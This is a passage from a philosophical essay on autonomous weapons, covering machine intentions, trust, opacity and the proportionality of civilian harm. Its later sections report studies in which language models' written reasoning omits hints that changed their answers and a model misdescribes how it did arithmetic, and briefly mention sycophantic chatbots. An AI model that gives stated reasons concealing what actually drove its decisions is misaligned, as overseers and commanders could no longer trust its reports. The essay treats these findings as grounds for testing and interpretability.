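| Limited classifier | No | No | Yes, as with a thermostat | Only to spare people, when it holds fire |
| Language-model agent | Unclear | Possibly | Disputed | Often yes |

An engineer can explain how the seeker moved the fins to make the radar munition dive, but only the people who launched it had reasons for the dive. Assuming that the munition "wants to reach the radar" still predicts its flight quite well, which is enough for Dennett to attribute the desire to it. Semler thinks that attributing mental states has to be useful for explaining what a system does, and here the design explains more, including why the munition will chase a decoy transmitter. On the formal test, the munition does not intend to destroy the radar, because it would dive even if another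 missile were certain to destroy the radar first.

The formal test gives a strange result for the limited classifier. At the house, with 1.6 expected deaths, the classifier fires. It would also fire if another missile were about to destroy the launcher, because the picture would still match, so under the test it does not intend the launcher's destruction. If eight people were at risk and the estimate were 3.2, it would hold fire. But if something guaranteed their safety, the estimate would drop to zero and it would fire, so under the test it holds fire with the intention of sparing them.

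It is hard to believe that a weapon sometimes intends to spare people but never intends to attack anything. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural test covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent. Bratman's account of intention is more helpful here. The limited classifier classifies each picture without reference to earlier ones. It will call off the strike when enough children run out of the house, but it won't look for another angle or wait for them to leave, because it has no plan to carry from one picture to the next.

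The language-model agent is harder to classify because it answers "Why?" fluently. Anscombe compares a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the notes. The agent's written reasons express an intention only if they work like the shopping list. If it writes "use the small warhead" and then issues a command for the large one, it ought to correct the command. An agent that only rewrote its explanation would be more like the detective correcting his notes.

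Bratman's account raises a similar difficulty. Semler takes an example from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, a game of twenty questions in which a person picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot seems to have picked nothing, since it names a different object each time someone regenerates its final answer. An agent that writes down its plan may do better, because each later step starts from that text. To be a commitment, the plan should stop the agent from reconsidering the large warhead every few seconds but still let it abandon the attack when the children appear.

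Language models pass some formal tests of intention. Ward and colleagues had a user tell GPT-4, a 2023 model, that he might be having a heart attack and ask whether to chew aspirin. It told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, this change means GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him an ambulance.

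### The dispute over language models

Much of the recent dispute began as a dispute about meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that what language models produce has no literal meaning because the models cannot have the necessary intentions. In their example, "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention determines whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Stone and Stojnić think the models' sentences do have meaning, which comes from public convention, but they largely agree that the models lack these intentions. Developers train chatbots to produce replies that people rate highly, which need not make a chatbot favour any particular claim, and a sycophantic one may agree with whatever the user has just said.

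These arguments are mainly about the intention to communicate, which is unusually demanding. A dog can intend to get a ball out from under a sofa without intending to tell anyone anything, and destroying a launcher is more like getting the ball. But Stone and Stojnić also argue that a system which just picks the option with the highest score may not be committed to anything in Bratman's sense. That argument does apply to weapons, including the drone with two warheads, which would switch to another option at once if the scores changed in that option's favour.

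Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, rejects machine agency more broadly, arguing that people set an AI system's purposes from outside and that the system has no internal representation of its situation. But if having purposes set from outside ruled out agency, an officer acting on orders would lack it too. The claim about representation looks wrong for at least some models, since List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found units inside language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened.

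*AI Wellbeing* (2025), by contrast, concludes that systems built around language models can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue from the way models use new names. In their example, a chatbot had to invent a new name for a historical figure. It chose "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, then gave facts about Starlight that were true of Robespierre. They think the simplest explanation is that it intended both names to refer to the same man. Semler replies that the chatbot could be producing the most probable continuation of the text, and that one such success would not justify treating it as an agent in general.

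Semler's own case against AI intentions relies on the instability of chatbots. Small changes of wording can reverse their answers, and users can talk them out of their apparent principles. Their mistakes also reflect their design. In experiments by Tom McCoy and colleagues, models decoded simple ciphers better when the hidden message was a common phrase. This makes sense for a system trained to predict text but is hard to explain by anything it might believe. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also regard instability as the biggest threat to the idea that these systems have minds. They suggest one possible reply, that each conversation creates a separate agent, but Semler finds this implausible.

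The strongest evidence of stability is more recent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked sixteen questions about each case, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. They used some of the answers to estimate the model's degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers. The predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

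This considerably weakens Semler's objection, which drew on earlier chatbots. But the study examined beliefs and did not test whether a model has ends that it keeps to when circumstances change. Many of its questions specified how bad each kind of error was, and so supplied the goals. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that consistent performance does not by itself justify attributing a mind, and may just make the illusion of one more convincing. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute them to a single running copy. If so, what engineers learn about one copy in a laboratory may not hold for the copy above the house.

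Semler observes that the better people understand how something works, the less they need to explain it by beliefs and desires. People stopped attributing purposes to volcanoes, for example, once they understood the geology. On an account like Dennett's, then, attributing intentions to a machine can be more useful when people don't understand how it works. A critic of machine judgement who accepts such an account can't confidently say both that nobody understands how the drone works and that it plainly has no intentions.

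### Behaviour that fits several explanations

Even if a machine has goals, its behaviour may not reveal which ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to infer the third. Biologists can safely assume that an animal wants food and safety, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are in doubt.

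Suppose a drone holds fire above the house, and it values destroying the launcher at 12 points. It may estimate a 0.4 chance of killing all four people and count each death as 10 points, which gives an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 × 10 = 16. Or it may estimate a 0.8 chance and count each death as only 5 points, which also gives 16. A drone of either kind would hold fire here, although the first gives civilian lives twice as much weight. Engineers could try to tell them apart by giving both the true probability, 0.4. The first would still hold fire, but the second's expected loss would fall to 8 and it would attack.

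This works only if the drones believe what the engineers tell them. Smith and colleagues found that models often treat a described situation as fiction, and that it can be hard to tell whether a prompt has changed a model's beliefs or only made it play a role. A change in the prompt may also have effects the experimenter didn't intend. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence more likely drew attention to what the text was about, but their test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him.

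Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see a precedent in attempts during the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited by anecdotes such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. When Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. The researchers had never ruled out the more ordinary explanation that the animals kept signing until they got what they wanted. If a drone's log reads "I must protect the family", engineers likewise need to rule out that the drone writes such sentences because its trainers rewarded it for writing them.

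So critics can safely say that the radar munition and the limited classifier have no intentions, at least in the sense of commitment to a plan. For the language-model agent, they can say only that nobody has established what it intends, if it intends anything. This is enough for their purposes, since learning that a drone had unknown intentions would not be reassuring.

### Three senses of indifference

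The other half of the premise, that the machine is indifferent, could mean three things. The machine may feel nothing for the people in the house. It may give their deaths no weight when it chooses. Or it may give them weight only because somebody built it to.

A machine can feel nothing about harm and still give it weight. The drone with two warheads presumably feels nothing, but it subtracts 5 points for each expected death, and it chooses an attack that is safer for the family despite a one-in-ten chance of missing the launcher. The radar munition gives harm no weight, so it would dive at a transmitter on the roof of a school just as it would at any other transmitter.

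The limited classifier is an intermediate case. It does not fire once the estimate reaches two deaths, but below that limit deaths make no difference to its decision. If one attack would cause 1.6 expected deaths and another, equally effective, would cause 0.32, it does not favour the second. A fixed limit leaves the machine completely indifferent to civilians in every attack it carries out, even though the limit may look like a modest amount of concern for them.

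Lack of feeling seems the least important of these for the argument. An officer numb with exhaustion may still choose the smaller warhead because she thinks the family's lives matter, and another may weep and fire the large one. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's unmoved soldier also complies with proportionality. Semler argues that even full moral agency does not require consciousness, and thinks present AI systems fall short of it for other reasons, including a lack of moral understanding. Feelings help keep people attentive to harm, and numb people often become careless, but fatigue does not reduce the drone's 5 points.

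Another objection is that a machine's concern is only built in. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks argues that judging morally requires being able to step back from any goal and ask whether pursuing it would be right. A machine with a specified reward can't step back from that reward. The drone can use the figure of 5 points per death in its calculations, but it can't judge whether 5 is enough.

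Where the concern came from can't be the whole problem, because people get theirs from parents, teachers and drill sergeants. A more important difference appears when someone tampers with it. If a new order told the officer to count each civilian life at a tenth of its usual value, she would notice, and she might refuse. If an engineer mistypes 5 as 0.5, the large warhead scores 11.2 and the small one about 10.6, so the drone will use the large one, and its software won't detect the error. But a machine that could judge 5 to be too low could also judge it to be too high, so the distance Sparks describes would bring its own risks.

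The argument needs a different sense of "indifference" depending on what it means for civilian harm to count as a reason against attacking. If the harm only has to affect the decision, the premise must mean that machines give it no weight, which is false of the drone with two warheads. If the decision has to come from real concern for the victims, the premise may well be true of every current machine, but the argument then depends on the doubtful requirement to act for the right reasons.

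Critics would do better to make the weaker claim that people can't presume a machine gives weight to civilian deaths. They can presume this to some extent about an officer they have never met, because nearly everyone learns that killing bystanders is terrible. The weight a machine gives those deaths depends on its programming or training. In a language model, nobody enters that weight as a number, and finding it would require evidence from the model's internals or its stated reasoning. This weaker claim supports the demand that somebody show how the machine judges, without asserting that the machine is indifferent.

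### Whether the commander's intention is enough

Whether an AI system has intentions may seem irrelevant, since nobody asks whether a rifle has them. John Searle, whom Stone and Stojnić quote, wrote that "our tools are extensions of our purposes". If the commander who launches the drone intends to destroy launchers and spare civilians, perhaps the drone does not need intentions of its own.

Landmines are a good test of this reply. Suppose a soldier buries a mine on a path to stop enemy patrols. She has no wish to hurt anyone else, and she has checked that the villagers have fled. Three years later, the villagers have returned, and a boy steps on the mine. The soldier had a lawful purpose, a sincere wish to spare civilians and a reasonable estimate of the harm, but nobody judged whether an explosion on that path would be proportionate on the day the boy stepped there. On Bratman's account,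 this judgement was missing because her intention stopped guiding anything when she walked away.

Perhaps she should have expected the villagers to return, and with better precautions her judgement might have been enough. International rules adopted in 1996 require armies to keep anti-personnel mines in fenced and monitored areas or to use mines that destroy themselves. If the field is fenced and the mines last only a month, very little can happen that the soldier has not already considered. The user's intention can therefore be enough when nothing relevant is likely to change between her decision and the explosion. Commanders may be able to arrange similar conditions for some autonomous weapons.

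The drone above the house differs because its commander never considered this house. Unlike a mine, though, it can respond to what it finds. If it turns away when the children appear, as she would have wanted, it is natural to say that the software is carrying out her intention, as a subordinate who understood her might. But this is true only as long as the software weighs things as she would in situations she never thought about. If a commander who sincerely wants to spare civilians launches the drone with the misplaced decimal point, it will still use the large warhead.

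## Trustworthiness, reliability and opacity

Before launching the drone, the commander needs some reason to think it will weigh the lives in the house properly. If she were sending an officer, her reason would be partly what she knew of his character, and if she were issuing rifles, it would be how rarely that model jams. Philosophers generally say she trusts the officer but only relies on the rifle, though they disagree about what distinguishes trust from reliance.

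### Reliance and trust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes trust as reliance on another person's good will, which leaves us open to betrayal. She gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. Similarly, customers may have no choice but to keep buying from the local shop after a poisoning scare. They can rely on guards to frighten off poisoners and on the owner's wish for profit, but they trust the owner only if they think he also wants them to come to no harm.

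The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article *Trust* lists several objections to defining trust as reliance on good will. We seem to trust strangers without supposing that they feel any good will towards us, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Some philosophers leave motives out and hold that trusting people just means judging it safe to rely on them. The political scientist Russell Hardin instead holds that trustworthy people look after our interests out of self-interest, because they want to keep up their relationship with us. The survey's counterexample to Hardin is an employer who treats the women who work for him well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He may be perfectly reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why. He resembles the unmoved soldier, whose good conduct also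 comes from a motive unrelated to anyone's welfare. Such conduct may not last, since the employer could lose interest.

By Baier's standard, nobody can trust the drone, because it has no good will. This follows from what she means by trust and is not evidence that the drone is dangerous. Patients sensibly rely on pacemakers to keep them alive, and pacemakers have no good will either. But Baier also points out that anyone we trust has some discretion over what we leave in their care, and has to understand the limits of that discretion. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded those limits, however well he means. A pacemaker has almost no discretion, but the drone has a good deal, because no formula settles whether the deaths in the house would be excessive. The commander therefore needs to know more about the drone than how often it breaks down.

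### Knowing what a weapon will do and knowing why

Roff and Danks (2018) apply a similar distinction to armies in *Trust but Verify*, and the slides for their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* set out the argument in steps. Soldiers need only "thin" trust in their equipment, which means knowing what it will do in familiar conditions. They need "thick" trust in one another because battles produce situations that no training covered, where a soldier can predict what a comrade will do only if she understands why he acts as he does.

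Roff and Danks consider weapons that recognise changes in their surroundings and plan beyond the immediate target. Such a weapon may do something new even in familiar conditions, so soldiers cannot predict it as they predict a rifle. They would have to trust it as they trust a comrade, by understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions. But the way armies now buy, train with and deploy weapons gives soldiers no chance to gain that understanding, and human ideas of belief and desire may not fit the machine anyway. Roff and Danks conclude that soldiers currently have no way to develop trust in such a weapon and that, paradoxically, the more autonomous it is, the less they can trust it.

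Suppose the enemy starts parking launchers beside a kitchen where refugees queue for food, and the drone hasn't been trained for this. Its record against launchers in open fields is a poor guide to whether it will hold fire. It would help much more to know that it subtracts points for each expected death and recognises people in a queue as civilians. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says that in a surprising situation people need to know what a system prioritises. He thinks developers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building ones that notice when the context has changed. An enemy will look for such changes, and they can be as small as a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, which can make the software in some cars read it as a speed limit.

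The weakest step is the inference from unpredictable behaviour to there being no grounds for thin trust. Someone playing a strong chess program can't predict its next move, but she can be almost certain that it will beat her. Similarly, a drone might approach from an angle that nobody foresaw and still reliably spare the family. This reply works less well for proportionality than for chess, though, because both players accept the result of a chess game, while the two sides may not agree on the result of a strike beside a house.

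Roff and Danks's account of trust also requires less than Baier's good will. A pilot who understands that the radar munition gives no weight to the children in a school knows to keep it away from schools. Some machines are easy to understand in this way. The drone with two warheads, for example, has written values of 12 points for the launcher and 5 for each expected death. A machine whose values emerged in training is much harder to understand.

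Soldiers may trust such a drone even if nobody has good grounds to trust it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that people already tend to overtrust highly complex systems.

### Reliability within stated limits

Many engineers and lawyers would say that trust is the wrong standard for an artefact. The legal scholar Tim McFarland notes that developers often describe the relation between people and AI in terms of trust, which involves accepting some uncertainty about what the system will do, while lawyers usually ask whether people can control it. On the lawyers' view, the manufacturer should state the conditions in which the drone works and how often it fails in them, and the commander should use it only in those conditions.

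In *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021), Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers define reliability as the probability that a product will perform satisfactorily for a given time under specified operating conditions. The law of war does not require perfect accuracy, which no weapon has ever had, and a single malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. But the Yugoslavia tribunal treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb.

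Whether the drone is trustworthy depends largely on what it is reliable at. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how people use words connected with trust and found that "reliable" and "capable" belong to performance trust, and "sincere" and "ethical" to moral trust. A system may find and hit enemy vehicles every time without taking account of who is nearby. Another may strike less often because its designers built in restraint, which makes it less reliable at striking but more ethical. Wood thinks people could reasonably, if a little awkwardly, call even an opaque system ethical when it always holds back in tests where the expected harm is high.

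So the defender of reliability should mean reliability at judging proportionality, which requires operating conditions that can be stated in advance. A manufacturer can state a maximum wind speed, and the drone can measure the wind. It is much harder to list every circumstance that would change a reasonable commander's mind about the house, or to build a drone that detects when it has met a circumstance not on the list. Even ordinary limits can go undiscovered. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Kwik and van Engers report that its developers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so its operators never learned of them.

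### People as handlers

Wood accepts that some weapons will never be fully predictable and proposes treating the people who use them as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. (Roff and Danks had also suggested a specialist handler, as well as training the weapon with the whole unit and changing how armies develop and buy weapons.) A handler does not know what goes on in a dog's brain but learns to sense when it may misbehave. Training also affects how a dog carries out a command. A hunting retriever told to fetch runs straight for the object, while a guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than transparency.

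Handlers would therefore take part in the system's training, learn what data it uses, and try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide whether to release it, and they would be responsible for what it did. Afterwards they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong. Wood wants them to view the system as a collaborator, even though it is not an agent.

Wood also admits that the comparison with dogs is imperfect. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while machines make them because of bad data or jamming, and one error in shared software can affect a whole fleet at once. Soldiers may also become too attached to robots. In one story he cites, a soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled one.

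The proposal would probably make autonomous weapons safer, since someone who has spent months trying to fool the drone will know things about it that no manual contains. But it faces two practical difficulties. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that intuition deserves confidence only where events follow stable patterns and people get enough feedback to learn them. A dog's ears and posture give its handler such feedback, but a drone that has mistaken a lorry for a launcher may fly exactly as it always does. A handler's feel for one version of a model may also mislead her about the next. Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version.

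A handler's role is also limited. Armies leave it to the handler, not the dog, to judge whether four deaths would be excessive. She makes that judgement before releasing the dog, and she is usually close enough to call it back. The drone above the house is out of radio contact. Its handler can usefully judge whether to release it over this district today, but the drone still has to judge what to do about this family.

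### Secrecy, skill and complexity

In a 2016 paper that Wood and Rebera draw on, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep a system's workings secret, users may lack the skill to read them, or they may be too complex for anyone to follow, as in large trained models.

The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. A government can demand access for inspectors if the drone's maker hides its code, and a commander who can't read code can bring someone who can. Neither step solves the problem when the drone's decision comes from millions of numerical weights, none of which stands for anything as simple as "family at home". Kwik and van Engers point out that people can picture at most three dimensions, while a model with only 17 variables needs 16 dimensions.

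Wood and Rebera also separate opacity in practice, where people could understand a system but lack the time or ability, from opacity in principle, where nobody could understand it. They think nearly all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. That seems too strong, because one of their reasons for opacity in principle is that the mathematics governing a system may not be known yet, and it may be discovered later. They give a more convincing example of a machine that rewrites its own program as it runs, so that nobody can be sure afterwards which code was running.

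A single weapon can also be partly opaque. The drone chooses between its warheads by simple arithmetic that anyone can check. But one input, the 0.8 probability that the family is at home, may come from a neural network whose workings nobody can follow. A critic who calls the drone's judgement opaque should say which part is opaque. If it is only the estimate, people can still see exactly how much weight the rule gives each expected death.

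### Opacity and legal duties

Kwik and van Engers argue that opacity can prevent states from meeting their duties at every stage of a weapon's use. Before a state adopts a weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires it to check whether using the weapon would break the law. Reviewers can measure an opaque system's performance in trials but may struggle to tell whether the system has learned the right thing. Before an attack, the commander must estimate the expected harm, so she needs to foresee how the weapon will behave where it will be used. After an unlawful attack, the state must find the cause and prevent a repetition, which is difficult if nobody knows why the weapon fired.

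Opacity may also shield the people responsible from liability. In 2017, a US appeals court held that a trader had intended to manipulate a market, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for software to place false orders. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee doubts that the prosecution could have succeeded without this testimony. If the trader had only told a learning system to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, he could have said that he never foresaw them. A commander could likewise say that she never foresaw what a drone did after she told it to destroy as many launchers as possible.

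Kwik and van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque weapon, one that offers no interpretability at all, could violate international law. But they don't expect the commander to audit the software when lives are at stake, and they cite the view that it would probably be enough for her to know how the weapon's inputs affect its behaviour. If that is right, her duty before an attack is to foresee what the drone will do, and she can do that without understanding why it does it. The opacity of the system's inner workings therefore does not make the drone unlawful to use, provided that its behaviour is predictable enough.

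### Whether officers are any less opaque

Wood's most direct objection to the demand for transparency is that people are opaque too. We trust one another without seeing into one another's minds, so trust can't depend on transparency.

Psychologists have found that people often can't see into their own minds either. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had affected them. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Using sleight of hand, the experimenters sometimes handed over the rejected photograph and asked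 for the reasons behind the choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps, and many explained a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

An officer's account of why she fired may be no more accurate. She may sincerely say that she weighed the family's lives when the deciding factor was that her unit had lost two soldiers that morning. These experiments show that people's stated reasons do not reliably describe the process that produced their decisions, although the choices involved were trivial and people may know their reasons better when they have deliberated.

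A critic of machine judgement can answer that we have other grounds for trusting people, including a shared psychology. Nisbett and Wilson's own results support this. They found that people's explanations of their behaviour closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described, and inferred that both groups were using common theories about what moves people. Such theories fail to explain how people choose between identical stockings, but they work well for many things that matter in war. Almost anyone can predict that an officer will hesitate when children run out of a house, and that exhaustion or a friend's death may make her careless. We have inherited no such theories about what makes a neural network careless.

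Critics also say that a commander can ask an officer beforehand what he would do if children appeared. His answer commits him, so he will feel some pressure to act on it. A language-model agent can answer the same question fluently, but the commander has much less reason to think that the answer will constrain what it does.

The last difference is that a state can punish people. Kwik and van Engers dismiss proposals to hold machines accountable, because the law of war imposes its obligations on people. But the fact that someone can be punished is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems. If an officer spares the family only because he fears a court martial, by Baier's standard we are relying on him rather than trusting him, much as customers rely on guards to deter poisoners. Fear also restrains him only when he expects someone to find out. And a state can punish the people who build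 and launch the drone, which gives them a motive to make it safe.

Engineers can also examine a drone in ways that nobody can examine an officer. They can copy its software, show it the same house a thousand times with one detail changed, and record every number inside it as it decides. People are opaque too, and some are still trustworthy, so opacity alone does not rule out trustworthiness. But the commander still lacks the grounds for trusting a drone that she has for trusting an officer, and engineers have to find those grounds by other means.

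### Stated reasoning and internal evidence

Wood cautions that explanations help only if users already have grounds to believe them, and that a system that gives misleading explanations may deserve less trust than one that gives none. This caution applies to a language-model agent that writes out its reasoning before it acts, even though the written reasoning seems to offer an easy way to see how it reached its decision.

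Researchers can check a model's stated reasoning much as Nisbett and Wilson checked the shoppers'. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Those models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the method still works. To test the drone, engineers could describe the same house with and without an enemy flag in the window. If the flag makes the drone more likely to fire but its reasoning mentions only the launcher, its stated reasons omit an important influence on its decision.

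Interpretability researchers instead study the numbers inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, and the researchers could show that this explanation was wrong. But they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and adding two numbers is much simpler than judging whether an attack is proportionate.

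Engineers looking for a representation of civilian harm inside the drone's model would usually use a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from the model's internal numbers. If the probe correctly predicts 98 times in 100 whether civilians are near the target, the model contains that information, but it may not use it to judge proportionality. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained language models on tasks for which certain features of a sentence, such as its tense, were useless, and found that probes could still detect those features inside the models.

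To find out whether the representation affects the decision, engineers have to change it and see what happens. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. They found that the model represented "rabbit" as a possible last word before it began the second line, and when they suppressed that representation, it wrote a line ending in "habit". In the drone's case, engineers could leave the picture of the launcher unchanged and raise the internal signal for civilians nearby. If the drone still fires however far they raise the signal, the representation probably has no influence on the decision. If the drone holds fire, civilian harm seems to count against attacking. The drone could also become more likely to fire, because it learned in training that crowds gather around valuable targets. A probe alone would not reveal that the presence of civilians was making an attack more likely.

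Even a good result could have other explanations. The signal might represent people in general, not just civilians, in which case the drone might have been protecting friendly troops, or the model might hold the same information in a second place that the engineers had missed. The engineers would also have to repeat the experiment in many situations, since a signal that affects the drone's decision beside a house may not affect it beside a bridge. Even so, such experiments could provide some knowledge of why the weapon acts, which Roff and Danks ask for. The experiments would also answer the critic who says that people can't presume a machine gives any weight to civilian deaths, though they would not show whether the drone gives those deaths enough weight. The drone's opacity is therefore a matter of degree, and engineers can reduce it without first settling whether the drone has intentions.

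### Who has to prove what

Evidence of this kind will often be inconclusive, and then the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Adil Haque offers the best support for the premise that whoever exposes civilians to lethal risk must show that the judgement is sound. In a passage that Zając quotes, he writes that "harming civilians is wrong unless it is proportionate". On this view, harming civilians is forbidden by default, and an attacker who can't tell whether an attack is proportionate does not have permission to carry it out.

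The permissive reading of the law is that it forbids only clearly excessive attacks. Haque argues against this reading in Just Security's *Proportionality and Doubt*, claiming that the law, and not just morality, requires restraint in borderline cases. Both sides can quote the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which gives commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment" but also says that civilians' interests should prevail when there is reason to hesitate.

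The choice between the two rules can change what the drone may do. Suppose commanders all value the launcher at 12 points, but some count each expected death as 5 points and others as 10. With the large warhead, the 1.6 expected deaths come to either 8 or 16 points, so reasonable people disagree about whether the harm is excessive. The permissive rule allows this strike, but Haque's forbids it. Both rules allow the strike with the small warhead, because the harm is at most 0.32 × 10 = 3.2 points and the expected advantage is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.

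Haque thinks it makes no difference whether the doubt is about facts or values. If everyone counted a death as 5 points but nobody knew whether the house held four people or eight, the harm would again be either 8 or 16. Attackers are already legally required to presume that people are civilians when in serious doubt. Haque argues that it would be odd to forbid an attack that may kill no civilians and allow one that will certainly kill some. He also suspects that commanders who were free to decide borderline cases would undervalue enemy civilians. A drone that learned from those commanders' decisions could pick up the same bias, even though it has no side of its own.

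The same choice arises for the decision to launch. Suppose the evidence shows only that between 70 and 99 in every 100 of the drone's strikes near houses would be proportionate. If the commander may launch unless the drone's judgement is clearly bad, she may launch, because the evidence doesn't show that it is. If she may launch only when its judgement is clearly good, she must keep it away from houses, because as many as 30 strikes in 100 might be disproportionate. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 98 and 99, say, she might be free to launch under either rule, and the choice between them would no longer matter.

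Someone who accepts the permissive rule for individual attacks still has reason to prefer the stricter one here. The duty to review weapons already requires states to look for evidence before adopting one, and Kwik and van Engers hold that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. A flaw in the drone's software may also repeat the same mistake wherever an army uses the drone, unlike a single officer's misjudgement of a borderline case.

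An obvious objection is that holding back can also lead to deaths. If the drone stays on the ground, the launcher fires on the town, and the people there may be just as innocent as the family. Haque's rule assumes that killing civilians is worse than failing to save them. Many people accept this, but it is harder to accept the more people there are in the town. Someone who rejects it would compare the expected deaths from attacking with those from holding back, and place no special burden on the attacker.

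Another objection is that the burden would rule out officers as well as drones, since nobody can prove that an officer's judgement is sound. This is a good reason not to demand strict proof. But armies have evidence about officers from their training, their answers to questions and what everyone knows about people. The premise can reasonably require equally good evidence about the drone, even if it is of a different kind.

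Haque's comparison between facts and values faces a harder problem. The house contains a definite number of people, whether or not anyone knows it, so an attacker who guesses four when there are eight is mistaken. It is less clear that there is a correct number of points for a death. If there is none, neither a drone that uses 5 nor one that uses 10 is mistaken, and "the risk of error", Haque's reason for restraint, needs some other explanation in borderline cases.

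## Whether there is an agreed standard of excessive harm to test against

The sixth premise is that a machine's record cannot show that its proportionality judgements are trustworthy, partly because nobody could mark it. Someone marking the drone's decisions would need to know how much expected harm would have been excessive for each house it flew over, just as a teacher marking a spelling test needs the correct spellings.

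### Lives and military advantage

Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both, and civilian harm and military advantage seem to be an example. The drone with two warheads can weigh them only because its programmers invented a unit, and they have no obvious reason to count an expected death as 5 points instead of 10. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan likewise says that getting from military value to a permitted number of deaths requires multiplying by a coefficient, and that nobody can say how large it should be.

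There is no agreed unit even for civilian harm. In *Collateral kids*, Provost and Wijenayake argue that harm to a child must count for more than harm to an adult. If two of the four people in the house are children and a child counts double, the expected harm is equivalent to 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 adult deaths instead of 1.6. At 5 points per adult death, that is 12 points, which equals the value of the launcher.

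People can still compare incommensurable things in extreme cases. Killing two hundred people to destroy one lorry is clearly excessive. Philosophers test harder cases with the small-improvement argument. Suppose a commander can't say whether destroying a headquarters is worth forty civilian deaths. If the two were exactly equal in value, reducing the deaths to thirty-nine would make attacking the better choice. But she would probably be just as unsure at thirty-nine, so the two don't seem to be equal, although neither seems greater. A sceptic can answer that a correct exchange rate exists and that she knows it too vaguely for one life to make a difference, but even then she couldn't give a programmer a figure.

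The philosopher Thomas Hurka avoids part of the difficulty by comparing lives with lives. In "Proportionality in the Morality of War" (2005), he suggests giving roughly equal weight to the lives of an army's own soldiers and those of enemy civilians. A state is allowed to care more about its own people than about strangers, but soldiers, unlike civilians, have a job that involves bearing risk, so the two considerations roughly cancel out. On this view, if shelling a position would save three soldiers, the army may accept about three civilian deaths as a side effect, but not thirty.

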